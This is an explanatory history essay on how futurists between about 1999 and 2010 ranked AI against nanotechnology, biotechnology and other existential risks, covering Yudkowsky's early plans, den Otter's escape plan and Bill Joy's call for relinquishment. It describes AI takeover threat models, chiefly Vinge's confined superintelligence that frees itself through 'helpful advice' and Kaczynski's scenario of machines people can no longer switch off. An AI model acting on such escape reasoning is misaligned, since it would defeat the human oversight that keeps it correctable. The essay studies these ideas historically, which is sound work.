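# How futurists of the early 2000s ranked AI risk against other existential risks

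## The communities, their vocabulary and what a ranking of risks can mean

Between about 1999 and 2010, a loose circle of futurists argued over which future danger was most likely to end humanity. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gave them their basic term. It defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The two main candidates were advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The futurists also discussed nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroids. At first, many in the circle ranked nanotechnology as the greatest risk and hoped that AI would help people survive it. By 2008, one influential group held that the outcome of AI would determine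 how all the other risks turned out, while sceptics thought AI a marginal risk.

Most of these people were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to extend human lifespan and ability beyond present biological limits. They came to the subject as enthusiasts, and many expected to live to see the machines they worried about.

### Mailing lists and institutes

Their oldest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, using the word to mean an opposite of entropy. In the early 1990s they founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the list. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom writes that the list was probably more important than the institute's conferences. He admits that the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best threads were in some respects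 far ahead of anything in books or journals. Bostrom joined in 1995. Other members included the economist Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager who would become the best-known advocate of putting AI first. The public record of the first years is thin because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private.

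Bostrom wanted a form of transhumanism that universities would take seriously. On 30 October 1997, he told the list in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (Bostrom 1997) that he would meet the British philosopher David Pearce that Sunday to plan a transhumanist association. Three months later, Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) introduced the World Transhumanist Association. Its stated mission was to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and to raise public awareness of the risks of the new technologies as well as the benefits.

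Nanotechnology had an older organisation, the Foresight Institute. Eric Drexler, who had worked out the idea of molecular manufacturing, and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded it in 1986 to prepare the world for the technology. Its gatherings brought nanotechnology and AI people together in person. At one in May 2000, Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation for AI. In July he formed the Singularity Institute and began working on the problem full time. Around then he also opened a second mailing list, SL4, for people who already took smarter-than-human machines for granted. At another Foresight gathering, in Palo Alto in April 2001, Bostrom presented an early version of his paper on existential risks. The paper's acknowledgments name people from across the debate, including Atkins, Hanson, the philosopher John Leslie, the nanotechnology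 writers Robert Freitas and Mark Gubrud, and Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems.

The communities continued to form ties. Hanson had known Drexler since 1984, when he moved to California and saw a draft of Drexler's first book. The Singularity Institute's director recruited Bostrom and Peterson as advisers after 2004. In 2005 Bostrom became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the study of existential risk a place at a university.

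Members of the circle had often read the same posts, sometimes each other's, so their agreement about a risk should count for less than agreement between strangers. This overlap did not make their views converge, however. In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list, debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists, reports that Yudkowsky said superintelligence will kill everyone if anyone builds it, and that More replied that people are all dying of old age anyway and that AI might save them.

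### Drexler, Vinge and Leslie

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing. It describes the assembler, a molecular machine that puts atoms where its program directs and can therefore build many things, including copies of itself. Thirty rounds of doubling turn one machine into about a billion, so self-copying could produce either a factory or a plague from almost nothing. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a passage that Freitas quotes in a paper on the Foresight Institute's website. Grey goo, which Freitas prefers to call "global ecophagy", is the accidental form of this disaster, in which self-replicating machines escape and consume the biosphere. Deliberate release by an army or a terrorist would be a separate risk, with different causes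 and remedies. Whether assemblers are possible at all was in dispute throughout the period. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, maintained that non-biological ones are not.

The second text came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who spoke at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He reasoned that, by any of these routes, minds better than ours would speed up research and so produce still better minds, with each round taking less time than the last. He allowed that it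 might never happen, because if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

Drexler had agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming and was dangerous, but thought that people could confine it and examine its results safely. Vinge replied by imagining that you are locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also distrusted rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He named human extinction as one possible result and doubted that it was the scariest. He did not compare its likelihood with that of nuclear war or a plague.

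Leslie (1996) attempted something closer to that comparison in *The End of the World*. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* reproduces his list, which separates well-recognised risks, such as nuclear war, disease and the greenhouse effect, from a longer set that people often overlook. Nanotechnology and computers are both in the overlooked set, along with supernovae and an unwillingness to rear children.

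In *The end is nigh*, an article on the book, Leslie (1996) also wrote that he had first put the total chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, an idea of the cosmologist Brandon Carter. The argument starts from Leslie's figure that roughly one in ten of all humans ever born is alive today. If humanity dies out soon, a person living now has an ordinary place in human history, but if it lasts for ages or fills the galaxy, that person belongs to a tiny early minority, perhaps one in 10,000. According to the argument, we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional, so we should consider early extinction more likely than we otherwise would.

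On those figures, our position is 1,000 times more likely under early extinction than under long survival. By Bayes' rule, a factor of 1,000 would raise a 5% prior probability of early extinction to about 98%. Leslie's own estimate was 40%, which corresponds to a factor of about 13, so he evidently gave the argument only partial weight. Others gave it no weight, and the reviewer for the London Review of Books thought the book most interesting as a study of how people go wrong about probability. Readers who share that view can still use Leslie's survey of the separate dangers, which does not depend on the 40% estimate.

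In that survey he already ranked computers above nanotechnology as a risk, at least for the near future, because he thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. His concerns about computers included machines that control nuclear weapons and information systems that might fail catastrophically. He was also thinking of AI researchers who expected computers to overtake people within the century, some of whom would have welcomed the replacement of the human race.

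### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. The term became common only in the mid-2000s, when a research community formed under that name around the AI developer Ben Goertzel. Earlier writers wrote "AI", "strong AI" or "transhuman AI", and readers have to infer from context how capable a machine they meant. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in practically every field. An upload is a copy of a human mind that runs as software. Making one would require scanning a brain in fine detail and reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan. Uploading appealed to people who feared that an artificial mind would not share human values, because an upload would start with the values of the person copied.

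"Singularity" was harder to define. In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the Extropians list to examine only Vinge's version of the idea. In the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he gives up after concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come once there are superhuman minds. In arguments about risk, the word mostly meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, with no assumption about how fast later changes would come.

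Vinge divided the possible futures into no Singularity, a "soft takeoff" and a "hard takeoff", which is a rise from roughly human level to superintelligence too fast for people to react. In the same exchange, Hanson quoted an essay by Yudkowsky that gives a simple model of how a hard takeoff might happen. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and computers as able as humans then take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the calculated speed becomes infinite.

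Hanson objected that the past did not fit this model. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and he did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve that time. Yudkowsky conceded that the model illustrated feedback and was not a realistic scenario, but he still expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year after the first AI with greater-than-human scientific ability. The speed matters because people can notice and correct a faulty AI if the rise takes decades, much as they do with other dangerous machines, but the first version has to be right if it takes a week.

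Two of the Singularity Institute's terms are associated with the fast view. A seed AI starts below human level and is built to improve its own design repeatedly. A Friendly AI is one whose goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself.

The last two terms name policies. Relinquishment, which Joy proposed in a 2000 magazine essay, means stopping the development of technologies judged too dangerous. Differential technological development is Bostrom's phrase for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. For nanotechnology, that would mean having defences against hostile replicators in place before many countries could build the replicators.

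### Four meanings of "the top risk"

Someone who calls AI the top risk may mean that it is the most probable cause of a catastrophe by some date. This probability is subjective. Bostrom, for example, counts the first atomic bomb as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have.

The claim may instead be about severity. If something goes wrong with AI, the result is more likely than other disasters to be "terminal", Bostrom's word for a disaster from which nobody recovers. A person can believe this and still think an AI catastrophe improbable.

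In a third reading, a ranking is the order in which technologies should be developed. Someone who ranks AI first in this sense recommends building it early because they think it would make later technologies safer. The same person could also think AI is the deadliest technology.

Finally, AI may be where additional money or effort does the most good. This depends on how much action can change the odds and on how much others are already doing. Asteroids are a very small risk, but Bostrom noted that spending more on tracking them would be a cheap way to reduce it.

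A small example with invented numbers shows how far these can come apart.

| | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that such a catastrophe is terminal | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| Cut in the other two extinction risks if this technology comes first | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Cut in its own extinction risk from the next $10 million of safety work | 10% | 1% | 2% |

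By chance of catastrophe the order is biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI. By severity it is the reverse.

The other two orders depend on the extinction risks themselves, which come from multiplying the first two rows: 1% for biotechnology, 5% for nanotechnology and 4% for AI. If each technology is equally dangerous in itself whether it comes early or late, developing AI first halves the combined 6-point risk from the other two, which cuts the total risk by 3 percentage points. Developing biotechnology first cuts it by 1.8 points and nanotechnology first by only 0.5, so the order of development is AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology. The next $10 million cuts the risk by 0.1 points if it goes to biotechnology, 0.08 if it goes to AI and 0.05 if it goes to nanotechnology, so the order for spending is biotechnology, AI, nanotechnology.

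All four rankings differ, so two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which risk ranks first. Nanotechnology is the most likely of the three to cause extinction in the table, but it ranks last on both practical questions.

Even people who agree on what "top" means can rank risks differently because they expect the technologies to arrive at different times. In 1996 Leslie ranked computers above grey goo largely because he thought grey goo was centuries away. A reader who accepted the rest of his survey but expected working assemblers by 2015 could easily have ranked nanotechnology first.

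## Yudkowsky, 1999–2000: nanotechnology as the likeliest killer and AI as the way to survive it

In January 1999 Yudkowsky was 19 and, unlike Leslie, thought that grey goo could arrive at any time. That month a member of the Extropians list asked how others expected the next few major technologies to turn out. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Major Technologies* that he expected collaborative filtering, software that sorts information by pooling many users' judgements, to put heavy stress on society, and alterations to the human brain to cause religious riots. He considered nanotechnology a wild card whose first uses would be entirely destructive. He named a seed AI as "our best hope" and grey goo, or a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat, as the "most probable kill". He expected the outcome to be settled one way or the other by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the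 latest.

Yudkowsky ranked nanotechnology as the most probable cause of extinction and AI as the most important technology to develop. Together, the two claims imply a race, because AI could save people only if it arrived before nanotechnological weapons killed them.

### Accident or war

Yudkowsky expected researchers at Foresight or the nanotechnology company Zyvex to publish their results naively, and somebody to then use those results to destroy the world. He suggested that the researchers work in threes and take the best available truth tests. Less realistically, he wanted their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

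Another member, Billy Brown (1999), replied the same evening that the people at Foresight took grey goo seriously and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it. He also denied that nuclear weapons could end civilisation, arguing that nobody had built enough of them even at the height of the Cold War. He wrote that a nuclear war in 1999 would kill huge numbers of people and set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but that the survivors would still reach a Singularity.

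Yudkowsky partly conceded both points. He thought Foresight's proposed "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would destroy hostile ones, might cope with malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military replicators. He expected deterrence to fail too, because a country could develop nanotechnological weapons with less visible preparation than nuclear ones, would gain more from using them and would have a better chance of winning with a first strike. Nuclear powers that felt threatened might then attack first. He asked everyone on the list not to start a nuclear war deliberately, and doubted that the survivors of one would do any better the second time. He guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet.

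Yudkowsky called Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen. Gubrud argued that roughly equal powers would feel pressure to start rearming first, and that once their forces were large and close together at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage. He expected the greatest danger just as the technologies emerged, when arsenals would be new, untested and secret. But in his account advanced AI runs the weapons factories, so the paper only weakly supports treating nanotechnology as a problem that AI would later solve.

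Brown answered that he had been thinking of accidents and agreed that military use was another matter. He thought the danger depended on when computers could do engineering design by themselves. If that happened well before anyone built an assembler, the first country with an assembler could turn out advanced weapons at once. A few weeks' lead would be enough for it to dominate everyone else, but Brown expected it to hesitate, and then a very short arms race would end in a war that few people survived. If automated design and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, governments would have time to adjust.

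Two days later, Brown bet on a future in which nanotechnology speeds up almost every other technology and superintelligences appear within a decade, with a side bet on AI arriving first. He said that if grey goo proved very easy to make, AI would be the only way to avoid being eaten. Yudkowsky objected that Brown had the effects of speed backwards. A sudden leap to mature nanotechnology would let the winner take over without much fighting, while primitive nanotechnology would lead to wars with half-finished weapons. Brown largely accepted this and described a "danger zone" of intermediate speeds, at which technology changes too fast for institutions to adapt but too slowly for the leading power to put itself beyond challenge. By then both thought the pace of progress mattered most, but neither had much evidence about what it would be.

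Some people on the list doubted the accidental scenario. Max M argued that if a simple machine could copy itself without limit under present conditions, nature would probably have produced one already. This is a reasonable objection to accidental goo, but it has little bearing on a weapon, which can be as complicated as its designers like. Yudkowsky's case had always focused more on war, and in August he wrote outright in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky 1999) that deliberately developed weapons worried him and goo did not.

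### Why the dates made AI urgent

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of making it, and probably less, in estimates that den Otter, another list member, quotes in a reply of 25 March. Yudkowsky thought a war with nanotechnological weapons ("nanowar") would realistically come before 2015, and a seed AI would reach superintelligence in 2020. His earliest date for nanowar was 2003, and his most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006. Nanowar comes first in both cases, by three years on the early dates and by at least five on the realistic ones.

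Yudkowsky told the list that AI might not be safe. When Paul Hughes asked in July why he thought superhuman AI was likely to be benevolent, Yudkowsky answered two days later, in a message to den Otter, that the evidence was so contradictory that people might as well flip a coin. He put the probability at 50%, and his "extremely pessimistic" figure was 10%. In October, Xiaoguang Li told him that humanity would almost certainly be insignificant to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, but would not put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity below 10% or above 60%. In January 2000, he agreed ("That's good enough for me!") when den Otter proposed that, without hard data, they should assume a 50% chance of AI causing human extinction.

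A simplified version of the argument shows why someone might still favor building AI quickly given such odds. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if AI comes first and a 5% chance if nanotechnology does, and that AI has a 20% chance of coming first. The overall chance of survival is 14%. Doubling the chance that AI comes first raises it to 23%. Making AI safer, so that humanity has a 60% chance of surviving it instead of 50%, raises the overall chance only to 16%, because most of the time the AI never gets built.

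If nanotechnology is instead decades behind, so that AI has a 95% chance of coming first, the chance of survival starts at just under 48%. Even guaranteeing that AI came first would add only about two points, while safer AI would add nine and a half. AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but the change in timing alone switches the best policy from speed to caution.

Yudkowsky also opposed waiting because he thought that effort would probably not change whether a superintelligence was benevolent. In the October exchange he wrote that if benevolent superintelligences were possible at all, it would be because nothing interfered with creating them, not because people had overcome resistance by heroic effort. On that view, delay would not make AI safer and would give nanotechnology more time to develop. He gave up this premise within a few years, and most of his later work depends on its being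 false. Even in 1999 he was not entirely consistent, since he also told den Otter that he knew how to program altruism into an AI.

Yudkowsky stated his doubts most frankly in the August post. He wrote that AI and nanotechnology had equal destructive power as weapons, but that "an AI can have a conscience". He worried that people might abuse AI, and that perhaps any technology able to save the world could blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to misuse it in between.

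### Den Otter's case for leaving

Den Otter also thought both technologies were dangerous, but he feared AI more than nanotechnology. In his March reply he described nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a "Power", the list's word for a godlike superintelligence, would have everyone else at its mercy. So he wanted to escape into space, perhaps to Mars, in a craft that could keep its passengers alive for about ten years, and continue research on uploading there. He argued that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

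Yudkowsky put the chance of a Mars colony at effectively zero. He thought the most one might hope for was an orbiting colony that used nanotechnology to support itself. He would choose a Power over ravenous goo, because only the Power might turn out to be kind. He also pointed out that if only den Otter was going to transcend, nobody else had a reason to help him build the colony.

Lyle Burkhead replied that the pair were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky agreed about Mars, which he called "Fantasyland", but defended his own forecast. He said Earth obviously had at least a 1% chance of being destroyed, and asked why the chance couldn't be 70% or 95%, since no mysterious force protects people from their own mistakes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a high figure is absurd on its face, but it gives no reason to believe his particular figure.

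In August he made a more specific argument against escape, based on a timetable for what would follow once nanotechnology existed. Military goo would take three months, spaceships six months, shields against accidental goo one year, a working lunar colony two years and uploading four years. The weapons would therefore exist before the spaceships and long before there was a colony to escape to, though he did not derive any of these intervals.

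Some of den Otter's objections hold up well. By July Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020 and the first upload in 2040. He had cited a paper by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle for the 2040 date, but den Otter looked it up and could not find the date in it. The paper was about mapping the structure of a brain, which Merkle thought would be feasible within ten to twenty years for about a billion dollars. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have the wrong source but said he still remembered a 2040 estimate from somewhere.

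Den Otter also pointed out that if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed, the five years between nanotechnology and AI gave people ample time to wipe out civilisation. That gap made AI urgent, but it also meant AI would probably come too late. He argued that nanotechnology left more room for error, because people could hide from it or even fight it successfully, but could do neither against a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence was the ultimate weapon. In June he had told Brian Atkins that not even the next galaxy was a safe distance from a Singularity.

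Their last disagreement was over odds. Yudkowsky gave den Otter at best a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload, and gave AI at worst a 10% chance of being benevolent, so he concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter asked whether he would step into a machine that killed him nine times out of ten. He also saw no reason to stop at six people when 6,000 could upload together. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could upgrade so many minds at the same pace, and that nanowar would come before a plan with so many preconditions could succeed. His answer again depends on the dates, because without an approaching nanowar den Otter's group could have taken as long as it needed.

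### *The Plan to Singularity*

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out how to develop AI sooner, so that it would not arrive too late. His announcement on 1 January 2000 gave a target date of 2010, assuming that work started soon. The plan opens by naming AI as the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote, and to avoid losing "we need to outrace nanotechnology."

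He proposed to do this by starting an industry. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, as others had written the Linux operating system. The first product would be an intelligent debugger that made software cheaper to write. Companies would adopt it for the savings, and their programmers and computers would then improve the AI much faster than a small team could. He wanted about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for three years.

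The justification for the order is in an appendix called "Navigation", his name for the art of choosing between possible futures. An action A gets a value by adding up, over every possible future F, the probability of that future given the action times how good it would be:

V(A) = Σ P(F | A) × G(F)

His example compares two actions. The first has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity. For the second, the chances are 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −x and anything else is worth 0, the second action is better whenever x is more than 0.5, because the larger cut in the chance of nanowar outweighs the small loss in the chance of a Singularity. He said that he never did this arithmetic himself and only needed the relative sizes to within a factor of ten. He concluded that the size of a probability matters less than how far an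 action can shift it.

This is why he would not hold out for uploading, even if an uploaded human might make a nicer superintelligence than an AI. He thought sabotaging AI to favour uploading would make both less likely and nanowar more likely. His first rule of navigation was "Don't toast the planet", and he thought it should outweigh every preference about which kind of Singularity to have.

The target dates come from what he called CRNS time ("current rate, no Singularity"), the date at which a technology would arrive if work continued at the present pace and no other technology on his list came first and sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting it for 2015, and adjusted for what had happened since. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or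 earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He kept AI at 2020, so the gap between the two grew from five years to ten.

| Date of estimate | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999, early dates | war from 2003 | 2006 |
| March 1999, realistic dates | war before 2015 | 2020 |
| July 1999 | 2015 | 2020 |
| January 2000 | 2010 or earlier | 2020 (target 2005–2010) |

Yudkowsky treated 2005 to 2010 as a deadline for AI and said explicitly that it was not the most likely date. He thought AI could meet it because money and programmers could speed up its development fairly easily. Uploading, which he put at 2040, was too far behind and much harder to speed up. He admitted that he was skipping over where these numbers came from. He also had trouble describing the nanotechnology disaster. He expected organisations to rush into military uses, blackmail or attack one another,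 and fight off people who tried to seize the technology from inside. But he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, and found it hard to imagine how any individual, let alone a government, would react.

In a long section called "If nanotech comes first", he plans for losing the race. He concedes that the deadline may be closer to 2005 and calls meeting it "damned tenuous". His first priority is now a survival station in space, which would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a society, exist before military nanotechnology does and stay out of the line of fire. Nine months after dismissing den Otter's colony, he is proposing something similar, though for the sake of the species and not the people aboard. Since nobody could build a station in time by starting after the breakthrough, he wants engineers to do as much of the design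 as possible beforehand, and suggests a research paper on the station's requirements as a start.

He thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, to run on the very fast computers that nanotechnology should make possible. It would make up for a lack of intelligence by searching through far more options. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, which by his figures examined a billion moves for every one that Kasparov considered. In January 1999 he had ruled out being rescued by such an AI, because it would need months of debugging and somebody would turn the Earth into goo in the meantime. Designing it in advance was meant to save those months. He said evolution's success made brute force worth trying, but did not claim to know whether it could reach human intelligence.

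Yudkowsky considered his other fallbacks weaker. Nanodevices attached to neurons might make a person clever enough to write the AI, but devices that work inside the body are harder to build than weapons for the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. People might also train themselves to notice their own rationalisations by watching brain scans, and a desperate government might hand control of nanotechnology to these unusually honest people, though he called that a fringe probability. He also planned for a nuclear war set off by the prospect of nanotechnology. By then he agreed with Brown that such a war would probably not wipe out humanity, and he expected it to set humanity back ten to fifty years. The same race would begin again afterwards, so he wanted to store knowledge of AI and computing where it would survive, perhaps in Australia.

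In October 1999, Yudkowsky's *The next 100 months* (1999) imagined success coming in July 2007, when the Singularity Institute would borrow the world's spare computing power for a day and announce an AI test in technical language so dull that nobody would suspect what was about to happen. Once the institute actually existed, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete and that a small private team might now be enough, without open source or an industry. By October 2000, the institute was presenting its target as a forecast on its website, with AI beyond human level expected between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

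### How the dates fared

None of Yudkowsky's predicted dates proved right. Boys Who Cried AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, correctly records that nobody developed transformative molecular nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015. But it attributes to him a chance of more than 70% that the technology would arrive in those years, whereas his March 1999 post gives a chance of at least 70% that humanity does not survive. As of 2026 there is still no general-purpose assembler. His 95% range for nanotechnology ended in 2020, which implied at most a 5% chance of this outcome. No seed AI took off by 2020 either. AI did become a large industry, and tools for programmers are an important part of it, as he had proposed, but long after his deadline.

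Yudkowsky's wrong date for nanotechnology matters more than his wrong date for AI, because the nanotechnology date was the reason for hurrying. If the plan had worked in 2010, humanity would have accepted a risk of extinction that he put at roughly even odds, to escape a danger that still had not arrived sixteen years later.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, from November 2025 at the earliest, satirizes these forecasts by pretending to revive the case for rushing to build friendly AI before nanobots kill everyone. Its author takes a figure of 10^52 possible future lives and supposes that more funding has only a one in 10^40 chance of saving them, which gives an expected trillion lives saved. At $3,000 per life, a charity evaluator's estimate of what it costs to save one, the argument implies that the world should spend $3 quadrillion. The author then claims at least a one in 10^48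 chance of personally building friendly AI within twenty years, and asks for $1 million a year. By the same arithmetic, that chance is worth 10,000 expected lives, or $30 million, which is more than the $20 million that twenty years of funding would cost.

The joke is a fair criticism of arguments that multiply a huge payoff by a probability nobody can check. Yudkowsky's 1999 argument was different, since he thought extinction more likely than not and gave AI roughly even odds of preventing it. With probabilities that large, expected-value reasoning is ordinary prudence, but his dates were wrong. His own appendix contains a rule that might have helped: if minor changes in the picture of the world change the advice, navigation is the wrong tool for the decision. The 2010 date for nanotechnology began as a remark in a magazine, and moving it to 2030 would have removed most of the case for haste.

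## Bill Joy's proposal to give up three technologies, and the replies of 2000–2006

Three months after Yudkowsky published his plan to outrun nanotechnology, Bill Joy reached a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could cause human extinction. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing whatever was too dangerous in these fields. By "robotics" he meant machines at least as intelligent as people, so his third field is what the Extropians called AI.

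Joy said his worry began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. He first raised his concerns publicly in October 1999, in a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *technology and humanity reach crossroads*, which he later expanded into the essay.

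### Why Joy grouped the three

Joy grouped the three technologies because their products could copy themselves. A bomb goes off only once, but an engineered germ, nanomachine or robot could multiply out of control. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years. Runaway copying was a familiar nuisance there that at worst disabled a machine or a network, whereas the new replicators would do their damage in the physical world.

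Joy also thought the new technologies would be much easier to obtain than earlier weapons. A nuclear bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy believed the new technologies would require only knowledge, which individuals or small groups could acquire. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. A year earlier, by contrast, Yudkowsky had mainly feared countries arming against each other.

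Joy's grouping fits germs and nanomachines better than it fits AI. His two main examples of the danger from intelligent machines hardly depend on the machines copying themselves, and neither involves small groups using easily obtained knowledge. The first is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which troubled Joy more than anything else in Kurzweil's book, where he found it. He admitted with difficulty that he saw some merit in its reasoning. In the passage, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until switching them off would be suicide. If people do keep control, a small elite holds it and no longer needs everyone else. The second example comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. A fixed number of sufficiently capable machines could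 bring about either outcome.

### Whether he ranked them

Joy roughly ordered the three technologies by when he expected them to arrive. Genetic engineering was already in use. American regulators had approved about 50 modified crops, and more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other species. He thought the breakthrough needed to build molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and that intelligent robots were possible by 2030.

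Joy based the last two dates on the same piece of news. He had expected computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010, and physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work soon, or ever. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving for thirty more years and end up a million times as powerful, which he thought was enough for an intelligent robot. He also expected profits from molecular chips to pay for the rest of nanotechnology. Manufacturers kept improving silicon chips well past 2010 without molecular electronics, and the twenty years Joy had allowed for assemblers ended in 2020.

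The essay does not rank the dangers by severity or probability. Joy worried that somebody might use genetic engineering to create a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which kills widely but selectively. He treated the other two dangers as more final. Grey goo could destroy the biosphere after a simple laboratory accident, and robots might replace the human species. He did not compare these two. He quoted Leslie's figure of at least 30% for human extinction and Kurzweil's "better than even chance" of coming through, but he did not divide these overall odds among the three dangers. He came closest to naming a top risk when he remarked that an arms race over all three technologies was perhaps the greatest, because such a race is so hard to end.

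Joy may have had a clearer ranking in mind than he put on paper. According to an audience member at a Stanford symposium that April, he talked mostly about pathogens that a disturbed person could make in a basement. That emphasis would put biotechnology first, at least in urgency.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy proposed relinquishment after rejecting two alternatives. One was to leave Earth, as den Otter had wanted to do. Joy asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and thought the emigrants would probably take the problem with them. The other was to build shields. He thought Drexler's proposed shield against hostile replicators could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere, and that no shield against any of the three technologies could be ready in time.

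Joy proposed to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he never said which kinds. He did not want to stop all genetic engineering, since he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. However, he did not draw the line inspectors would need between acceptable and unacceptable work in any of the three fields.

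To enforce the ban, Joy wrote, inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, because commercial and military work in these fields look alike. Companies would have to open their secrets to inspection, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they would suffer for it. Joy expected strong resistance.

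Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. The American decision fits his argument well, because he attributes it to a fear that others could easily copy such weapons once they were developed. The 1972 treaty is a weaker precedent because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Biological weapons also had no commercial value, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to be among the most lucrative ever invented.

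The Extropy Institute replied within weeks. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on future technologies and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The first charge is overstated, since Joy had spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, and his essay discusses Drexler and Leslie and cites a paper on regulating nanotechnology from Foresight's website. The second charge is stronger, because Joy had not estimated how likely relinquishment was to succeed or asked what would happen if it failed.

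### Kurzweil's order

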